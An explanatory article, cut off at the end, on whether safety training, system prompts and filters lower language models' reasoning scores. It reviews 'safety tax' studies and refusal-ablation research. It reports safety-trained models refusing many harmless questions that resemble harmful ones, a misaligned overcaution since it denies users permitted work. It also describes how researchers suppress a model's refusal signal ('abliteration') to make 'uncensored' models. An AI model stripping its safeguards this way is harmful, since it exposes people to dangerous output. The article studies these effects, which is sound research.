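# Whether developers' restrictions lower the measured reasoning of language models

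## What counts as a restriction, and what does a reasoning score measure?

A large language model is a neural network that a developer trains on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these networks into assistants and limit what the assistants will say and do. They train a model to refuse certain requests, give it standing instructions, and place filters around it. A restriction is anything a developer adds to set such limits.

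Many users suspect that restrictions make models worse at thinking. This can be tested by giving two versions of one model, one more restricted than the other, the same test that requires inference and comparing their scores. Such tests cover mathematics, science and programming, and some cover theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel and to predict their behaviour from it. If the restricted version scores lower, it may have lost the ability to solve some of the problems, or it may still have the ability but withhold the answers. Public argument about "censored" models tends to confuse these two explanations. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how developers build an assistant, because they add restrictions at several stages, and these do not all affect the same thing.

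### From base model to assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model on text. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. This takes months for the largest models. The result is a base model, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, call "just a fancy autocomplete". It does not converse, and it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer.

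Instruction tuning trains the base model to follow requests, using examples of good responses and people's judgements of which responses are better. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse or handle carefully the requests that the developer judges harmful, usually belongs to the same phase, so most instruction-tuned models have had both. But a model can learn to follow instructions before it learns to refuse them, as an early version of GPT-4 did. Nathan Labenz, who probed that version for dangerous behaviour before GPT-4's release, described it in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. It did whatever a user asked, with "no refusal, no chiding", and answered even when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible.

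More recently, developers have added training aimed at reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning in a language model as producing an answer from a prompt and its context, together with the intermediate steps that lead to the answer. A user can ask for those steps by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write them out without being asked. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, in which a simple program checks whether the final answer is right and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer.

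After training, a developer can still restrict a model without changing its weights. A system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the user's message, gives the model standing instructions. A safeguard classifier, which is a separate program, screens requests or answers and can block them. Some services then send the blocked request to another, usually weaker, model, a step called fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a clear example of restriction outside the weights. The two products have identical weights, but Fable, the one on general release, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

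| Where the restriction acts | What it changes | Lost ability or withheld answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (safety training) | The numbers behind every answer, including answers on harmless subjects | Possibly both |
| Standing instructions (system prompt) | The text in front of the model; the weights stay as they were | No lasting loss. While in force, instructions can make the model decline, or work through a problem less thoroughly |
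| Outside filter (safeguard classifier) | Which requests reach the model and which answers reach the user | Withheld answers only. With fallback, a weaker model's answer replaces the original |

Only a restriction in the weights can permanently destroy an ability. No developer would intend that, but it could happen as a side effect. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, a computer scientist who studies how models change between versions, compares modifying a model to gene editing. He says a change made for one purpose may affect other things, and nobody yet knows how to make the change precisely. Researchers call a drop in reasoning scores caused by safety training the safety tax. The analogy makes such a tax plausible, but experiments are needed to determine whether it occurs in a given model and how large it is.

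### What a score counts

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a rule for marking them. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, gave GPT-4 official practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination and measured the percentage it answered correctly. On a set of 2,173 questions, GPT-4 scored 83.76% when the prompt contained only the question and 86.65% when the prompt first showed five sample questions with their answers. Changing only the prompt therefore raised the score by almost three points. Elicitation is the general term for the prompts, tools and thinking time that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance.

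Results on the same exam show that a score can overstate the ability it seems to measure. Nori and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could process only text, and 314 of the questions referred to photographs, graphs or other media that it never received. With the five samples in its prompt, it still got 69.75% of those questions right, helped by the written part of the question and by ordinary test-taking strategy. That figure therefore doesn't measure skill at reading medical images.

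Refusals can lower a reasoning score, and how much depends on how they are marked. Nori and colleagues used a setting in OpenAI's software that steered the model towards the valid answer letters, which made it unlikely to decline. For an older version of ChatGPT, they used another team's figures, which excluded indeterminate responses. Many benchmarks mark anything other than the right answer as wrong, including a refusal.

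A model that can solve 90 of 100 problems but declines 20 at random will give about 72 correct answers, because it would have solved about 18 of the 20 it declined. It scores about 72% if refusals count as wrong, and about 90% (72 out of 80) if the marker leaves them out. More generally, a model with accuracy *a* that declines a share *r* of the problems at random will score *a*(1 − *r*) on average when refusals count as wrong. A model that answers every problem but has lost a fifth of its skill would also score 72%, and nobody could tell the two apart from the total alone.

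Leaving refusals out of the score works only if they are random. Suppose the 20 declined problems include all 10 that the model would have got wrong. It then answers the other 80 correctly and scores 100%, which overstates its ability. Leaving refusals out can also change what the test covers, as when a filter blocks questions about biology.

Abstention includes refusing, hedging and saying "I don't know". On benchmarks that deduct marks for wrong answers, a cautious model may score higher by abstaining. Anthropic reports that, in tests of factual recall, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error, so the net score alone would not show that the newer model answered noticeably more questions correctly.

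### The popular claim and its evidence

The belief that "uncensored" models are smarter is often stated much more strongly than any of this would support. *The Autopsy of the Leash*, a 2026 essay on the newsletter platform Substack, calls alignment (training a model towards intended behaviour) "controlled demolition of emergent reasoning" and describes each refusal as the suppression of a system that could have solved the problem. The essay relies in part on figures about prime numbers that have circulated since 2023. Those figures show a score falling sharply without any refusal or demonstrated loss of ability.

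Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on questions such as whether 17077 is prime, and found that accuracy had fallen steeply. All 500 of their numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes. The March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version did the arithmetic. A typical response listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without dividing by any of them. The original score fell because the model's usual answer had changed from "prime" to "composite" on a test where "prime" was always correct.

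The newer GPT-4 also appeared to decline on the comparison's programming test. It had begun to add explanatory text around its code, and the test checked only whether the whole output would run as a program, so answers with the extra text failed even when the code was right.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nothing in the data suggests a loss of capability, and their case on the prime numbers is strong. Their wider premise is now less convincing. They wrote that chatbots acquire their capabilities in pretraining, while the later and cheaper fine-tuning shapes behaviour and can "both elicit and suppress capabilities". That was a fair description in 2023, but a survey by Wang and colleagues describes large gains in mathematics and programming that developers have since obtained from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Arguably, this training only draws out abilities the models already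 had. But if later training can improve a model's reasoning, it might also impair it.

The other much-repeated piece of evidence is a drawing of a unicorn. Microsoft researchers had early access to GPT-4 in 2022, and one of them, Sébastien Bubeck, wanted a task whose answer could not be on the internet. According to Bubeck on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), the task was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. GPT-4 wrote code for a crude but recognisable animal. This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio programme from the same year, reports that the researchers then deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to put the horn back. GPT-4 put it on the head, which would be unlikely if the model had merely memorised a picture.

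Bubeck went on to give talks about these experiments. In the version of the story that spread, the drawings improved while OpenAI continued to train GPT-4, then got worse once the company began training the model for safety. Bubeck's accounts on the podcast and the radio do not include this part. He presents the unicorn as evidence of what an early GPT-4 could do, and compares it with the older ChatGPT or with the researchers' expectations.

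If the unicorn drawings did get worse as people describe, that would be more interesting than a rise in refusals, because the model would still be attempting the task but doing it worse. It would also be very weak evidence, since it rests on one prompt, drawings that people judged by eye, and unreleased versions that outsiders could not retest. Developers change many things between versions, so timing alone cannot show that safety training caused the decline. Drawing a unicorn is also a poor guide to performance on a mathematics exam or a theory-of-mind test.

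The drawing test has remained in use longer than the model. In December 2025 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to continued progress on it with a "5.2" version, according to Blockchain News' *Unicorn Eval 5.2 Demonstrates Advancements in AI Model Evaluation* (2025). OpenAI trains its released models for safety, so that training has evidently not stopped the improvement, but this does not show how well the same model would have drawn without it.

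### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test changes only the restriction. With a filter or a system prompt, the tester can switch the restriction on or off while keeping the weights, test prompts and thinking time the same. Safety training changes the weights, so the nearest equivalent is to give two copies of one model the same further training except for the safety part, then test both with the same prompts and thinking time. The different kinds of less restricted version vary in how closely they meet this standard.

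Base models are the least restricted but also the worst comparison for restricted models. They lack instruction tuning as well as safety training, so a low score may reflect only wrongly formatted answers. OpenAI chose not to use the base model as a comparison in its GPT-4 system card because expert testers had found it hard to work with.

A helpful-only model, an internal version that a developer makes without training it to refuse, is much closer to what the test requires. Anthropic has one for Mythos 5.1 and describes it as having no safeguards. Outside evaluators engaged by the company may also test a model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both. Ordinary users and most academics have no such access, so the firms that made the leading commercial models largely control who can make the best comparison.

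Researchers elsewhere can make a substitute from any model whose weights are free to download. They find the internal signal linked to refusing and suppress it, which produces a refusal-ablated model. Others can repeat the procedure and check the result. But the edit itself may damage the model, so a lower score afterwards would not prove that the original safety training was harmless.

Developers give vetted customers trusted-access versions, which relax some of the filters outside the model. Mythos 5.1 is one of these. Anthropic describes it as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and no safeguards in another. The second description cannot be true of the model's weights, because Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do. Comparing it with Fable can show how much the filters lower measured reasoning, but not how much safety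 training does, because both versions have had the same training.

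## Does safety training lower reasoning scores?

Safety training can lower reasoning scores, in some experiments by more than 30 percentage points. The size of the loss depends heavily on what the training examples look like and on whether the training also includes reasoning problems. Most of the evidence comes from academics who took open models that others had trained to reason and then trained them to refuse, so it may not apply to the commercial models that most people use.

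### The alignment tax before reasoning models

Before chatbots were in wide use, researchers already worried that alignment might weaken models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described a possible "tax" on performance that would leave aligned models weaker than unaligned ones. The team, at Anthropic, tested a mild intervention by placing 14 invented conversations, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, before each problem and comparing scores with and without them. Their models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters (weights). On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did much worse with the conversations, while the two largest did noticeably better.

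The team also tested the models on Lambada, which measures how well they predict the last word of a passage. Scores fell slightly at every model size, both with the conversations in the prompt and after the team trained their effect into the weights. The layout of the questions affected scores much more than either.

None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of refusal training. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

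Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported such a drop in 2022 after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to guide training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, applied the same procedure to OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They taught it to follow instructions, then trained it on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared its scores before and after the second step. As training went on, the model's answers came closer to what people prefer, but its scores in translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Its scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

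Lin and colleagues compared two versions that could both follow instructions, which avoided the drawbacks of using a base model. But the second training step targeted helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and refusals may have had little to do with the drops in performance. Translation is also a poor measure of reasoning.

### How to calculate the tax

The survey by Wang and colleagues defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause. A definition like that is no help in finding out whether the loss occurs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use one that allows for a gain. Write *J*(before) for a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems before safety training, and *J*(after) for its average afterwards. Then:

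change = *J*(after) − *J*(before)

tax = max(0, *J*(before) − *J*(after))

The change in score can be positive or negative. The tax is the size of any drop, or zero if the score stays the same or rises.

One comparison used a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training a smaller network on R1's output. The model was given safety training with STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples that reason through a safety policy before answering. After this training, its score fell from 56.67 to 53.33 on AIME 2024 (30 questions from an American mathematics competition), from 92.80 to 90.40 on MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), from 39.76 to 36.14 on LiveCodeBench (programming), from 89.63 to 83.54 on HumanEval (also programming), and from 48.62 to 43.91 on MMLU (knowledge of 57 academic subjects). The average fell from 65.50 to 61.46, a tax of 4.04 points.

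The choice of tests matters because a model's average score can rise even when its score on one test falls. On a smaller model from the same family, a reinforcement-learning method called TARS raised the average from 45.94 to 46.04, which counts as zero tax, but the MMLU score fell by more than three points.

### A loss of 31 points

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found much larger losses. They simplified the process of building a reasoning model to two stages. A developer first trains an instruction-tuned model to reason at length, then trains it to refuse harmful requests. For the first stage, they downloaded models that had already been trained this way, chiefly s1.1-32B, which other researchers had built from a 32-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen family. They did the second stage themselves with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example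 responses, and went through 1,000 examples five times.

They ran the second stage with two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they assembled themselves, every harmful question leads to the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. The other set was a sample from SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before it declines. In one SafeChain example, the model responds to a request for classified details of FBI investigations with several paragraphs on possible reasons for the request, the relevant law and the potential harm.

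Huang and colleagues measured reasoning with AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They measured safety by asking 1,000 harmful questions and having another model judge how many answers were harmful.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
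| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals (DirectRefusal) | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals (SafeChain) | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training raised the average score by almost 23 points but undid much of the original model's safety. Safety training with short refusals then nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the average by 30.9 points, to below where it had been before reasoning training. Training with reasoned refusals halved the harmful answers and lowered the average by 7.1 points.

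Results on GPQA were similar for two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, a DeepSeek model and LIMO. Training on short refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1.0 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The same training lowered LIMO's score by 8.1 points, while its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO therefore lost reasoning without becoming safer, which does not fit Huang and colleagues' description of the safety tax as a trade-off between reasoning and safety.

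These scores don't distinguish lost ability from withheld answers. A model trained five times on 1,000 copies of "I should not answer this question!" might produce the same thought when given a mathematics problem. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found signs of this. They trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, on DirectRefusal and gave it harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The original model refused none of them, and the retrained one refused about half, often in the stock phrases of its training examples. Xie and colleagues say those phrases explain why the retrained model's responses to mathematics problems shared so little wording with the original's. If they are right, part of the 31-point loss comes from refusals or from thinking that stopped after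 one sentence. Researchers could check by making a refusal-ablated version and measuring how much of the lost score returned.

### Why SafeChain gave a different result

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported almost no loss of reasoning ability from safety training. The researchers trained two DeepSeek models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on the paper's full set of 40,000 safety examples. The larger model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, while its MATH-500 score fell from 86.6% to 83.2%. The smaller model's AIME score fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, while its HumanEval score rose from 39.0% to 63.4%. LiveCodeBench scores hardly changed for either model.

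Huang and colleagues say that their result contradicts this one, but both can be correct because the two teams ran different experiments. More than half of the full SafeChain set consists of harmless requests with helpful answers, whereas Huang and colleagues used only harmful requests from it. Training on full answers to harmless requests counteracts a general tendency to refuse. When Sun and colleagues compared safety methods on harmless prompts that look dangerous, the SafeChain model declined 2% of them and the STAR-1 model declined 35%.

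The studies also differed in how closely the trained models were related to the model that wrote the examples. A larger DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's responses, so Jiang and colleagues' two models learned from text in a familiar style. Huang and colleagues trained one DeepSeek model on SafeChain, and it was the one that lost only a single point. Jiang and colleagues' models also gained less safety than the short refusals provide. On StrongReject, a set of requests that a model should decline, the smaller model's share of safe responses rose from 36.4% to 53.4%.

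The gains in reasoning deserve some scepticism. Sun and colleagues tested the same seven-billion-parameter model on HumanEval before any safety training and got 89.63%, against Jiang and colleagues' starting score of 39.0%. The model evidently showed less than half of its programming ability under Jiang and colleagues' settings, so the rise to 63.4% probably reflects better elicitation, such as code in a form that the test could run. A control experiment supports this explanation. Jiang and colleagues trained the same model on the same requests with GPT-3.5 answers that contained no reasoning, and its HumanEval score rose almost as far, to 62.2%. The gain on AIME amounts to eight more correct answers out of 30. SafeChain seems to have done little harm to these two models, but the results don't establish that it made them reason better.

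### What causes the loss?

Researchers have proposed that safety training lowers reasoning scores because the training text is too unlike what the model would write itself, because the refusals are too short to exercise reasoning, or because the training overwrites weights that reasoning needs. These explanations can overlap, but they suggest different fixes, and a fix that works is evidence for the explanation it is based on.

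The GPT-3.5 control kept SafeChain's requests but replaced its responses with GPT-3.5's. Training on this version lowered the smaller model's LiveCodeBench score from 39.3% to 14.5%, while the score was 39.6% after training with SafeChain's own responses, so the new responses must have caused the drop. GPT-3.5's responses were unlike the model's own writing and also contained no reasoning, and either difference could explain the result equally well.

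#### Unfamiliar text

Xie and colleagues tested the first explanation with a method they call distribution-grounded refinement. Before safety training, they asked the model to restate each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words. If the rewrite was longer than 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), or the model commented on the instructions instead of following them, they used the original text. They then trained the model on the resulting examples in the usual way. The table gives average reasoning scores on four tests for s1.1-7B and for the 32-billion-parameter version, for which AIME replaces one of the four.

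| Model and safety examples | Before safety training | After training on the original text | After training on the model's own rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| 7 billion, R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| 7 billion, STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| 32 billion, DirectRefusal | 68.4% | 47.0% | 60.1% |

R1-ACT is a set of examples in which the model works out what a request means, judges whether it is harmful and then decides how to respond. Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal on the smaller model, more than half of that from R1-ACT, and a fifth of that from STAR-1. Safety stayed high in most cases, but the 32-billion-parameter model responded safely to 82.0% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) with the rewritten text, compared with 91.6% with the original.

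In another experiment, the team kept the number of examples at 600 and raised the share that the model had rewritten from none to all. Reasoning accuracy rose steadily from 29.0% to 66.4%. A steady rise is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, so unfamiliar text is probably a cause of the lower accuracy.

Style is unlikely to be the only cause of the lost points. A reasoning model asked to restate a six-word thought will usually write a longer one, so rewriting DirectRefusal may change the amount of reasoning as well as the style. STAR-1's examples already contain careful reasoning, so rewriting them is less likely to have this side effect, and it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 lost points.

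#### Short refusals

Huang and colleagues' main comparison supports the idea that short refusals cause the loss in reasoning, since DirectRefusal lowered scores more than four times as much as the reasoned examples did. But the original version of R1-ACT, whose examples reason in three steps, lowered s1.1-7B's score by 36.7 points, nearly as much as DirectRefusal's 39.3. According to Xie and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues' *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that shorter safety reasoning gives a better balance between safety and reasoning, the opposite of what we would expect if short refusals were the cause.

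A fixed refusal phrase may do more damage than brevity, because the model can learn to produce it regardless of the question. A few examples are enough to teach the phrase. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on only ten DirectRefusal examples, and its average share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 89.3%. With all 1,000 examples, it reached 99.5%. But the ten-example version also refused about half of the harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A better test of length would have one model write long and short versions of the same refusals, with varied wording in both.

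#### Overwritten weights

If reasoning and refusing rely on some of the same weights, training for either could disturb the other. Yan, Xu and He (2025), in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, tested whether training for reasoning weakens refusal. They trained six models on ordinary mathematics problems and then gave them 300 malicious requests. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of harmful responses rose by an average of seven percentage points.

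Yan and colleagues also recorded which neurons, the network's small computing units, were most active on mathematics problems and on malicious requests. In Qwen3-4B, every layer contained neurons that were highly active on both. In a related model that sends its input through specialised sub-networks, 83% of layers had no such neurons, and that model gave fewer harmful responses. This makes interference plausible, but shared activity does not show that safety training overwrites anything. The researchers call for experiments that intervene on the neurons.

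Methods that limit changes to a model's weights come closer to testing whether safety training lowers reasoning scores. Lin and colleagues blended a model's weights from before and after human-feedback training, using different proportions for different layers. With Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, this raised the reading-comprehension score from 37.47 to 38.93 and the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23, and the model won slightly more comparisons against GPT-4. The gains are small, and partly reversing training that lowered scores should raise them regardless of what caused the drop.

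According to Xie and colleagues, *Reasoning-Preserved Safety Alignment for Large Reasoning Models* (Chen et al., 2025) presents a method that estimates how sensitive a model's reasoning is to each weight, using a statistical measure called Fisher information. The method then freezes the most sensitive weights during safety training. If this preserves reasoning that ordinary safety training damages, the most likely cause of the damage is that ordinary training overwrites weights the reasoning depends on.

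Xie and colleagues also used QLoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of adjusting all the existing ones, on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples. The model's average reasoning score rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and its share of safe responses from 38.3% to 98.7%. So a model can learn to refuse with no measured loss of reasoning. With the original, unfamiliar text, the share of safe responses stayed at 38.3%, which suggests that the model learned almost nothing from it. The two runs are therefore a poor comparison of the two kinds of text, but the first still shows that safety and reasoning can both be high in one model.

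#### Automatic rewards and mixed training

Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the conflict during training with SAVeR², a method that uses reinforcement learning on safety examples and reasoning problems together. A program checks the mathematics answers and runs the code. For the safety examples, GPT-4o grades whether the model's reasoning assesses the danger, whether anything harmful appears, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the reply offers something useful.

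At each step the method calculates two gradients, each a direction in which to change the weights. One, *g*ₛ, would improve safety and the other, *g*ᵣ, would improve reasoning. If the two point in partly opposite directions, a step towards safety makes reasoning worse. The method then removes the opposing part of the safety gradient:

corrected *g*ₛ = *g*ₛ − [min(0, *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ) / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²] *g*ᵣ

Suppose a model has only two weights, a reasoning gradient of (0, 1) and a safety gradient of (3, −1). The dot product of the gradients is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, which is negative, so they conflict. The formula changes the safety gradient to (3, 0), which still improves safety but no longer moves the second weight against the reasoning gradient. If the dot product is zero or positive, the formula leaves the safety gradient unchanged.

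Sun and colleagues prove that the corrected step does not harm reasoning as long as the steps are very small. Larger steps can still add up to a loss of reasoning ability, and they derive an upper limit on that loss. The proof also covers only the kind of reasoning problems in the training set, and a benchmark may test something else.

The method did well on average. The seven-billion-parameter model discussed earlier fell from 65.50 to 64.82, a drop of 0.68 points compared with 4.04 for STAR-1, and the averages of the smaller and larger models rose slightly. But the seven-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.76% to 33.73%, a loss of ten problems out of 166. Sun and colleagues' claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is too strong, because this model lost six points on one of its two programming tests.

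The researchers also removed parts of the method to test what each contributed. The LiveCodeBench score was 30.13% without the reasoning problems in the training mix, and 32.53% with the problems but without the gradient correction. The problems therefore helped more than the correction on this test, although both differences are small. Reinforcement learning alone did not prevent the loss in reasoning. Two standard methods, PPO and GRPO, with a single reward for safe responses, lowered reasoning scores by 3.40 and 3.75 points, about the same as STAR-1.

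Reasoning averages also don't measure one drawback of SAVeR², an increase in refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The original model refused about 5% of these prompts, and the safety-trained model refused 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the rate to 22%. Mathematics and programming tests contain few such prompts, so a model can refuse many more of them while its benchmark scores barely change.

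### Do the results apply to leading developers?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their two-stage process simplifies how DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek's report describes a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". Huang and colleagues instead trained their models on refusals alone, with no reasoning problems to maintain what the models had learned, and they caution that their findings may not hold for reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that mixing safety and reasoning training reduces the loss of reasoning ability. A developer that works as DeepSeek did would therefore probably see a smaller loss than Huang and colleagues measured.

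The size of the safety tax varies even between academic studies. Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B, with the same number of passes through the examples and the same learning rate. On the three tests that both teams used, the average loss was about 16.5 points, roughly half the 30.9 that Huang and colleagues had found in a single run of that training recipe. The results differed most on MATH-500, where the retrained model scored 74.4% in one study and 48.8% in the other. Some of the difference may come from how the teams ran the tests, since Xie and colleagues limited the model to 5,000 tokens of thinking and answer.

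Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem. Safety training with STAR-1 lowered the scores of Sun and colleagues' models by 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at seven billion and 4.7 at 14 billion. The closest test to the scale of a leading model is their run on the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. After training with SAVeR², its score on MMLU fell from 86.63% to 85.29%, while the share of responses with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%. The loss of 1.3 points is small, but MMLU depends heavily on knowledge. DeepSeek had also already given R1 some safety training, so the result measures only the effect of adding more.

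Rankings of finished models offer some indirect evidence. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), from researchers at Huawei, compares the safety of 32 open models and ranks three reasoning models highest, two of them from OpenAI. Developers can evidently produce models that reason at length and also refuse reliably. The ranking does not show how well those models would have reasoned without safety training, so the training may still have weakened their reasoning.

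The academic results give little reason to believe that safety training has lowered leading commercial models' scores by anything close to 30 points. The largest losses came from training on repetitive refusals that the model had not written, with no reasoning problems mixed in, and a developer can avoid all three conditions. A loss of a few points is much harder to rule out. It appeared under several methods meant to prevent it, and few people outside the developers have access to the helpful-only models that would help detect it in a commercial product.

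## Do models reason better once safety training is undone?

Safety-trained models mostly do not reason better when researchers suppress their tendency to refuse. Their scores on harmless tests usually change by no more than a point or two, though scores tend to fall in models that reason at length. This counts against the popular belief that refusals hide a model's full ability. But it does not show that safety training left reasoning unharmed, because suppressing refusals does not return a model to its state before that training.

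### Scores before and after

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurements in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models, all now old, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found that a single internal signal largely controls whether each one refuses. They then removed this signal from each model and compared the result with the original on six tests. The table summarises the changes in percentage points.

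| Test | What it asks | Average change | Range | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions on 57 academic subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 | 3 of 13 |
| ARC | School science questions | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 | 4 of 13 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 | 5 of 13 |
| TinyHellaSwag | The most plausible way to continue a passage | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 | 5 of 13 |
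| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 | 3 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 | 0 of 13 |

Excluding TruthfulQA, scores fell in 43 of 65 comparisons and rose in 20, but most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were all losses, with Qwen 7B dropping 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B dropping 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande. On GSM8K, which needs the most step-by-step reasoning of the six benchmarks, the largest gain was Llama-2 70B's, from 53.0% to 54.5%.

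TruthfulQA is different because every model did worse on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. A model that has lost its tendency to refuse may be more likely to accept a false claim. If so, the refusal signal was helping these models answer correctly.

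*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) suppressed the refusal signal in six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. As a control, it separately suppressed a random signal in the same models to see how much damage the editing does by itself. On 1,000 MMLU questions, suppressing refusal changed the scores by between −2.1 and +0.7 points, and suppressing the random signal changed them by between −0.6 and +0.5. Only Qwen3-32B stood out, falling from 74.7% to 72.6% without its refusal signal but scoring 74.8% without the random one. On 1,000 questions, a gap of two points could still be chance.

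Neither experiment tested long reasoning. The MMLU run limited each answer to four tokens, too few for the models to write out any reasoning. Arditi and colleagues also left out the conversational format that chat models normally use, so they could have missed a drop in reasoning performance that appears only when a model is acting as an assistant.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, repeated the exercise with four open reasoning models on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond (a hard subset of GPQA) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard Mini (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The refusal-ablated models did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. For example, a drop in that range would take a score of 60% to between 57% and 42%.

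Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal and general ability are harder to separate in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. This fits the earlier finding that some neurons are highly active on both mathematics problems and malicious requests. It also suggests that the intervention itself damages the model. After one version of the intervention, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish about 40% of its responses to harmful requests, up from 2.4%, and some of its reasoning looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The benchmark scores come from a different version, which raised the rate of unfinished responses only to 4.1%, so endless reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole drop in scores.

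GPT-OSS-20B is also the only one of the four that the researchers describe as having had explicit safety training. The other three learned to reason by imitating the output of larger models and may have picked up their refusals the same way. For those three, the experiment tests the effects of the edit more than the effects of undoing safety training.

### When a changed disposition looks like a changed ability

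A test score depends on a model's inclinations as well as its ability, and suppressing refusal can change both. Arditi and colleagues made some preliminary checks and saw no change in the models' behaviour apart from refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked harder and found several. (Abliteration is a popular name for refusal ablation, and people who share "uncensored" models online often make them this way.)

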